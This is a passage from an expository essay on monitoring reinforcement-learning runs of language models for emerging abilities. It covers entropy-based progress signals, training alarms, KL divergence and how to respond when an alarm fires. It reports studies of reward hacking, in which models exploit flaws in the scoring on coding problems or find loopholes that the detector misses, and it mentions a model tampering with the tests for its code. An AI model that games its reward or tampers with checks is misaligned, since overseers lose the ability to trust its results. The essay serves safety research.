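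Rewards on an unsolved problem carry almost no information about this progress. If the chance of a correct answer rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the chance that a group of eight answers includes a correct one rises only from 0.08% to 0.8%. In nearly every group, all the rewards are still zero. A covariance computed from them would also be zero, so simply substituting rewards for losses in the method of looking for correlated losses won't work.

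Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for a sign of progress in the wrong answers instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,024 maths problems for ten steps, with eight answers per problem at each step. At each token they computed the entropy $H_t$ of the model's predictions, whose exponential $e^{H_t}$ is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between. They then compared the start of an answer with the whole:

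$$d=\frac{\text{average of } e^{H_t} \text{ over the first 20\% of the answer}}{\text{average of } e^{H_t} \text{ over the whole answer}}.$$

If the model chooses between three tokens on average at the start and 1.5 overall, $d$ is 2. Wrong answers to problems that the model later solved tended to have a higher $d$ than wrong answers to problems it didn't solve. The formula isn't specific to mathematics and doesn't require an answer key, so $d$ is one of the more promising task-agnostic signals for reinforcement learning.

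The signal may identify problems that are already within reach rather than an approaching change. Zhu and colleagues continued training twice from the same checkpoint. In one continuation, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. Many of these changes could be luck. If a model has a constant 1-in-64 chance of solving a problem and tries 64 times at each of two checkpoints, there is a 23% chance that it will fail every time at the first and succeed at least once at the second. Zhu and colleagues also chose the 20% cut-off because it separated the two groups most clearly on these runs, so the signal needs to be tested on new runs.

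Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC carries over to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns on average and the most it could earn. In their main setting, the cheese was in the corner more often than in any other single cell, and the networks went through three phases. They first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner, picking up any cheese on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average LLC rose from 28 in the first phase to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

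The LLC rose when regret dropped, and Elliott and colleagues do not report that the rises came first. The order of phases also depended on the settings. When a delayed reward counted for nearly as much as an immediate one, some networks skipped the middle phase. A hidden Markov model fitted to runs with three phases would therefore be a poor guide to runs with other settings.

### Alarms for failing runs and known exploits

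People who train models by reinforcement learning already monitor several quantities that aren't tied to a particular skill. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warning signs appear in most failing runs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly collapses. They include falling entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards and a sudden rise in the gradient norm, and the guide recommends setting alarm thresholds for them before the run. However, these alarms are meant to detect a model losing abilities, and the same reading can also precede a gain. The spread of rewards is zero when a model has collapsed into giving one answer, but also when it is still failing every attempt at a problem it will soon solve.

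Another common measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the model gives to its answers with those of a reference model from before reinforcement learning. It measures how far the model's behaviour has moved, but not in what direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models can severely exploit an imperfect reward even when developers keep this divergence small. A small divergence therefore doesn't rule out a harmful change. But the survey also says that monitoring for exploits one known symptom at a time is unsustainable.

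The most successful forecast in this area is of reward hacking, a behaviour that the forecast's developers had already named. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicted when at least half of a model's answers to coding problems would be reward hacks. Its simulator assigns each problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and learns from earlier runs how training changes them. It starts from answers sampled before the new run and uses no data from the run itself.

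The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicted the median onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of each recipe were used to predict the others. The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of onset, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%.

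This forecast depends on a detector for two known loopholes and on earlier runs with the same pool of problems. If a model found a third loophole that the detector missed, the simulator would count those answers in one of its other two categories. Deng and colleagues have therefore shown that a change during reinforcement learning can be predicted, but only after someone has observed it in smaller runs.

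### Abilities that need tools or long tasks

Even a very large sample of ordinary text would not test many abilities that matter in reinforcement learning. For example, a model can tamper with the tests for its code only in an environment where it can reach them. A probe set for such an ability would have to include complete environments, and running the model in them at each checkpoint would take far more compute than calculating losses on stored text.

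Long tasks also make progress harder to see, because all-or-nothing scoring hides improvement on single steps. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task only 12% of the time. Scoring each step would show progress earlier, but someone would have to know what the steps are and how to score them. The model might also solve the task without those steps.

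Some abilities appear after training has finished. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. This made existing models much better at mathematical tasks without changing their parameters. New tools can have the same effect. No signal computed during training can show when such a gain will happen, because the checkpoint is identical before and after it. At best, a monitor could detect the earlier transition that made the gain possible.

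### Acting on an alarm with no known content

Barez and colleagues propose a general procedure for acting on warnings during training, though they note that no published system carries out all of it at scale. Developers would choose a quantity to monitor, set an acceptable range for it in advance, intervene if it left that range, and then test the model again.

An alarm that doesn't identify the new ability could trigger this procedure but couldn't guide every step. Filtering the training data requires knowing which data produces the ability, and checking that an intervention worked requires a test for the ability. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint and continuing on the same data would probably lead to the same transition. Safety rules that set a threshold for a named ability also can't take effect until someone has a test for that ability.

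Saving extra checkpoints is still useful, because it preserves the evidence until someone knows what to look for. A full checkpoint usually holds each parameter, along with two running averages per parameter that the training algorithm needs. At four bytes per number, this comes to 1.2 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Ten false alarms would use 12 terabytes of storage, a small expense for a developer that can train such a model. The developer could also keep a rolling set of recent checkpoints and discard them only if no alarm went off, which would preserve the steps before the alarm.

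Broader testing takes more work and can give false reassurance. CSET points out that evaluations can usually show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. If the tests find nothing, the alarm may have been false, or the ability may lie outside both the tests and the probe set. Some tests are also too slow to run after every alarm. Trials of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks took almost a year from the release of GPT-4 to develop and carry out. A realistic response would be to run a large automated set of tests, then manually search whatever had changed between the two checkpoints.

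A pause gives people time to do this before the model learns more, but a false alarm delays the whole run. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 14 alarms for every 4 real transitions it caught. If the developer paused for a day after each alarm, it would pause for about 3.5 days per real transition caught. Most new abilities are harmless, and if one transition in 20 is dangerous, that comes to about 70 days per dangerous transition caught. That might be acceptable for a severe enough danger, but few developers would agree to it based on a signal that nobody has tested on new runs.

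The choice of which errors the alarm is tuned to avoid should also depend on the response it triggers. Barez and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular text, such as private information. A miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute, so Biderman and colleagues argue for catching as many cases as possible. The same reasoning favours a sensitive threshold for saving checkpoints. A false alarm that pauses training is much more disruptive, so a developer could require a stricter threshold for pausing, or wait until a comparison of the saved checkpoints had found a change in behaviour.
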